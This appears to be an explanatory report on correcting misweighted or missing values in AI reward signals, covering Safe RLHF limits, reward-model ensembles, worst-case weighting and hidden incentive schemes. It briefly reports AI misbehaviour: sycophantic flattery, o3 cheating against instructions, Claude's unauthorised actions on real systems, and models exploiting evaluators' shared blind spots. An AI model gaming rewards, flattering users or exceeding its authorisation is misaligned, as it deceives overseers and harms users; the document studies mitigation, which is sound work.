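Written principles are meant to cover values that a list leaves out. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, generally favours good judgement over strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does include. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to have written the rules itself, and to act well in cases that rules "might fail to anticipate". If this works, a model could protect a value that no one listed, because that value would follow from the reasons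 for the listed ones.

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models can apply written principles to their own answers. Given a set of principles, the models wrote an answer, then evaluated, criticised and revised it, with no extra training. The method was particularly good at reducing rare but serious violations, which matters for values that would barely affect a reward based on average quality. But the models had been given the principles in question, so the study doesn't test whether they would protect a value that the principles left out.

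Two less encouraging cases from 2025 show that a model can neglect a value that has been described to it when training has rewarded something else. The April update made ChatGPT flatter its users even though OpenAI's guidelines already warned against sycophancy, and o3 kept cheating when METR told it to use only intended methods. Neither case tests a constitution that gives reasons for its values.

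It is hard to tell how much of a model's good behaviour comes from the reasons in the constitution, because the constitution also mentions many values directly. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) draws on a list that breaks the constitution into 211 behaviours, and a model that behaves well in a new situation may be following one of those. Claude's unauthorised actions on real systems in 2026 don't show how much the reasons matter, because those models weren't compared with the same models trained without the reasons. A direct test would remove one value from the constitution, keep the reasons for the others, and check whether a model trained on the edited version still protected the missing value.

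## How can wrong weights be corrected or made less harmful?

If a proxy already has a term for every value, the designer only has to change the weights. But the designer may not know how much each value counts now or how much it should count. Several remedies are meant to make errors in the weights less harmful.

### Finding the weights a proxy really has

When a scoring formula is public, anyone can work out which trade-offs leave the score unchanged. U.S. News ranks American law schools by a weighted sum. In 2013 the weights were 40% for reputation, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' success in finding jobs and 15% for faculty resources (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018, *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*).

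Suppose each measure runs from 0 to 100. A school that loses 10 points for jobs loses 2 points overall, which it can recover by gaining 5 points for reputation. The designer can ask applicants whether they would accept that trade. If they would give up at most 4 points for jobs in return for 5 for reputation, jobs should have 1.25 times the weight of reputation, instead of the current half. Knox and colleagues made a similar check when they calculated how many crashes were acceptable under a driving reward.

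A reward model has no formula that shows how much each attribute of an answer counts, so the designer has to change one attribute and see how the score changes. Suppose a plain correct answer scores 1.0, adding a compliment raises the score to 1.4, and adding a factual error to the plain answer lowers it to 0.7. If the two effects add up, a flattering answer with an error scores 1.1 and beats the plain correct one, though few users would accept an error in exchange for a compliment. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) mentions stress tests of this kind, which separate gains from exploitable features from gains due to better content.

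These exchange rates apply only to answers similar to those tested, so developers need to repeat the check as training changes the model's answers. If the score doesn't change when an attribute does, the proxy probably omits that attribute. However, someone has to think of an attribute before they can test it.

### Asking people to choose between values

Developers learn little about a rater's weights when one answer is better in every way, because any positive weights would explain the choice. They learn more from pairs that force a choice between values. Suppose one answer is 2 units more helpful and another is 3 units safer. A rater who picks the safer one must give a unit of safety more than two thirds of the weight of a unit of helpfulness. If the same rater then gives up 1 unit of safety for 2 of helpfulness, a unit of safety must have less than twice the weight of a unit of helpfulness.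 More pairs narrow the range, but real raters are inconsistent, so developers need many votes on each kind of trade-off.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) note that when a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. They worried that asking for a single overall ranking would confuse raters, so they asked for one ranking by helpfulness and another by harmlessness. This gives cleaner scores for each value but doesn't settle how much weight each should get.

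Conflicting pairs don't reliably reveal a missing value. If the reward has terms only for helpfulness and safety, fitting the weights will attribute a choice made for privacy to one of those two, much as the robot arm treated concern for a person's body as concern about a laptop.

### Setting limits instead of weights

Dai and colleagues settled the exchange rate by setting a limit on harm. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then looked for the most helpful chatbot whose average harm stayed within the limit. The chatbot's training reward is

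helpfulness − λ × (harm − limit).

The *multiplier* λ is a weight that changes during training. It rises while average harm is above the limit and falls when average harm is below the limit, but it never drops below zero.

An example shows why a moving weight can work better than a fixed one. Suppose a chatbot can either answer a dangerous question or refuse. Answering scores 1 point higher than refusing for helpfulness but incurs a penalty of λ, and the original model answers 20% of the time. As in the earlier sycophancy example, let training under pressure β multiply the odds of answering by e^(β(1 − λ)).

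| Penalty (λ) | Answers at β = 2 | Answers at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 99.98% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 0.2% |

Reducing the rate to 2% requires a penalty of about 2.25 at the lower pressure and 1.25 at the higher one. A developer who fixes the penalty in advance would therefore need to know how strongly training will optimise. If the developer sets a 2% limit instead, the multiplier λ moves towards the right penalty in either case. Its final value also helps auditors, because a λ of 2.25 means that one dangerous answer counts as much as 2.25 points of helpfulness.

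Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Human judges found the resulting model both more helpful and less harmful than the original, and the method balanced the two aims better than a fixed weight. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images and reports that it balances the aims better than ordinary training on human feedback.

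*Safe RLHF* limits only the average harm score. Harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below, so 99 answers at −1 and one at +90 average −0.09, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be safe but used the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two later methods that tighten the limit. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the model meets it, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm. That paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between helpfulness and harm while the model writes.

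Developers can also combine limits and weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps fixed weights for values that developers are willing to trade and gives each value with a limit its own multiplier. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* takes a lot of computation because it trains a reward model, a harm model and the chatbot itself. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, so someone has to choose its size again.

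A developer can also limit the reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. The developer first trains a model without a limit and notes the proxy score at which true quality starts to fall. Later models train only up to that score. This keeps them from pursuing an overweighted value indefinitely, but finding that score requires a trustworthy measure of true quality.

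A limit doesn't reward the system for doing better than the limit requires. If the limit is 2% dangerous answers, for example, the system gets no reward for reducing the rate from 2% to 1%. A badly chosen limit can therefore do as much harm as a bad weight, though people may find it easier to discuss an acceptable rate of dangerous answers than a penalty of 2.25 points.

A limit helps with a missing value only after someone has named the value and found a way to measure it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, adds that a system can satisfy every safety limit and still game a reward that fails to capture the true objective.

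### Making the worst-served value count most

No weighted sum could rank the balanced delivery route first, but scoring each route by its weaker attribute did. A sum of logarithms also favors balance, though less strongly, because each attribute has diminishing returns.

Suppose a system divides 10 units of effort between two qualities that deserve equal weight, but the designer gives the first too large a weight.

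| Multiplier on the first quality | Plain sum | Sum of logarithms | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 and 0 | 5.2 and 4.8 | 4.8 and 5.2 |
| 10 | 10 and 0 | 9.1 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 9.1 |

In the logarithmic column, the number multiplies the logarithm. Both alternatives turn a 10% error into a small imbalance. A tenfold error still does harm, but under the last rule the system neglects the quality the designer overrated, because multiplying a score by ten makes a poorly served quality look well served. The designer therefore needs to put the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

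For language models, the best evidence for scoring by the minimum is Cheng and colleagues' success with scoring a solution by its worst step, but they applied the rule to steps rather than values. When a response is scored by its lowest-rated value, one faulty measure can dominate the result. If the politeness score is stuck at 2 out of 10 whatever the model writes, raising any other score above 2 doesn't improve the overall score.

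Developers can also reach a balance by combining outputs. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, study a designer who gives copies of the same model different simple rewards. One copy might look for papers on one topic and a second copy for papers on another, and the designer then merges their lists. They prove that merging can produce results that no single reward in their model would produce, and they illustrate this with language models in a small reference-finding task. But merging only helps if it does one of three things:

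- produces something that no single copy could produce
- brings together qualities that each copy pursued separately
- escapes a limit that each copy had run up against, such as a fixed link between good material and errors

None of these methods directly protects a value that has no term in the objective. The lowest listed score can be high while an unlisted value is at its minimum, and a copy of the model will protect the missing value only if someone instructs it to.

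### Allowing for uncertainty about the weights

A designer who can't find the right weight may still know a plausible range. Suppose the delivery robot's designer thinks a broken parcel is as bad as a delay of between 100 and 1,000 seconds. The high kerb breaks one parcel in ten, so on average the damage is as bad as a delay of between 10 and 100 seconds. If the robot plans for the worst case, 100 seconds, it avoids the kerb, because the kerb saves only 20 seconds.

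Caution can also make the robot reject the better option. If the kerb saved 80 seconds, the robot would still take the ramp, although with a true weight of 600 the kerb would leave the customer 20 seconds better off. Caution also fails if the range doesn't include the true weight. With a range of 5 to 50 seconds, even the worst weight makes the kerb look worthwhile.

Averaging over the range doesn't make the robot cautious in this way, just as it didn't for the agent that was unsure about lava. When the reward is a plain weighted sum, the robot behaves as if the designer were certain of the average weight, 550.

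*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) applies worst-case planning to language models by training them against an adversarially chosen reward model. This guards against uncertainty from limited data on people's preferences. Planning over possible weights doesn't directly help with a missing value, because an absent term contributes nothing at any weight. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained against wrong weights did reduce the harm from omitting political cost, but probably because the terms in its objective indirectly protected that value.

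Singha instead reduces a reward when it seems unreliable. The method trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and collects several people's ratings. The more the networks or the raters disagree, the less the reward counts. In small grid worlds and simulated robot-control tasks, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The raters were simulated and the tests didn't include language models, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the method would work for chatbots.

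The method assumes that disagreement is high wherever the reward is badly wrong. If raters all slightly prefer flattery, they will agree and the discount won't apply. A missing value might show up as disagreement if some raters take it into account and others don't, but not if none of them notice it.

### Averaging several reward models

Developers often train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and average their scores. If one model overvalues lists and another undervalues them, the errors partly cancel. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share. If three models weight flattery at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.3, even if the right weight is zero.

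How much averaging helps depends on how similar the errors are. If J models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6.

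All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question. On three sets of questions, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the time, compared with 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2% for the best single judge. A panel can still be a sensible precaution, because someone choosing a single judge in advance might not pick the best one. But more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and a panel of independent judges.

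*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) is the classic test of ensembles against reward hacking. It used reward models to choose the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the same system. The larger model preferred the chosen summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in the last stage of training, and 90% with five trained separately from the start.

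However, all five models shared some errors, and training a chatbot on their average amplified them. Lists appeared in about 8% of answers in the original data but roughly half of the trained chatbot's answers. Summaries doubled in length. When training rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which was an easy way to avoid numerical errors.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains in a proxy carry over to the true reward when the two are close enough, and uses this to explain why averaging helps. But in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators improved at school maths for a while and then got worse, even as its reward kept rising, apparently because it had found tricks that worked on every evaluator.

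Some developers treat disagreement between reward models as a warning of error, but Afrin and Shihab prove that this can't reveal an error the models share. If three models all score a flattering answer 1 point too high, they agree, and their scores are the same as if the answer really were 1 point better. Only outside evidence, such as a known correct answer, can distinguish the two cases.

It is also unclear whether cautious ways of combining scores beat a plain average. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The plain average picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for both the lowest score and a penalty for disagreement, a difference well within chance. These rates are low because only 3%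 of the answers were correct. Averaging all five models' scores beat using a single model by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

An ensemble of reward models can't restore a value that none of its members has learned. If raters never saw or considered leaks of private data, every model trained on their votes is likely to ignore such leaks, and so is the models' average score.

### Hiding which task will pay more

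Employers can also hide the weights from workers. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions. In a model by Ederer and colleagues, a worker finds one of two tasks easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If both tasks openly pay the same rate, the worker does only the easier one.

Now suppose a coin toss decides which task pays the full rate β and which pays a fraction k of it, and the worker learns the result only after doing the work. Putting all the effort into one task has become a gamble, so a worker who dislikes risk does some of both. The difference between the two efforts is

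ln((λ − k)/(1 − kλ)) ÷ (rβ(1 − k)),

where λ is now how many times as costly the harder task is and r is the worker's dislike of risk. Let the harder task be 20% more costly, the full rate be 1, and the losing task pay nothing.

| Dislike of risk (r) | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 or less | All | None |

The employer has to compensate the worker for the extra risk, so hiding the weights isn't always worthwhile. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme is better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker doesn't mind risk enough to do both tasks, or if the employer's wish for balance is weaker than the worker's preference for one task. Hiding beats every open scheme they consider when the employer wants balance strongly enough and one of these conditions also holds:

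- The worker only slightly prefers one task.
- The worker is very averse to risk and the measures contain little noise.
- The noise is very small or affects both measures almost equally.

They compare only pay formulas that are weighted sums. A complicated open contract could in principle do better, but workers might not understand it.

The method doesn't transfer easily to AI, because standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward regardless of risk. A coin toss between two sets of weights therefore gives the same incentive as their average. A developer could make the system cautious by training it on the lower of the two possible scores, but that is worst-case planning again and doesn't require hiding anything.

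Hiding the weights doesn't encourage effort on a task that has no chance of earning a reward. It can help when a value is missing only because measuring it every time costs too much. Ederer and colleagues extend their model to many tasks, of which the employer measures and rewards a random few. An AI system that maximises average reward would also respond to random checks if it can't predict them and the reward or penalty is large enough. For example, a developer who can check only one answer in 20 for leaks of private data could make the penalty for each leak found 20 times as large, which keeps the average penalty the same as if every answer were checked.
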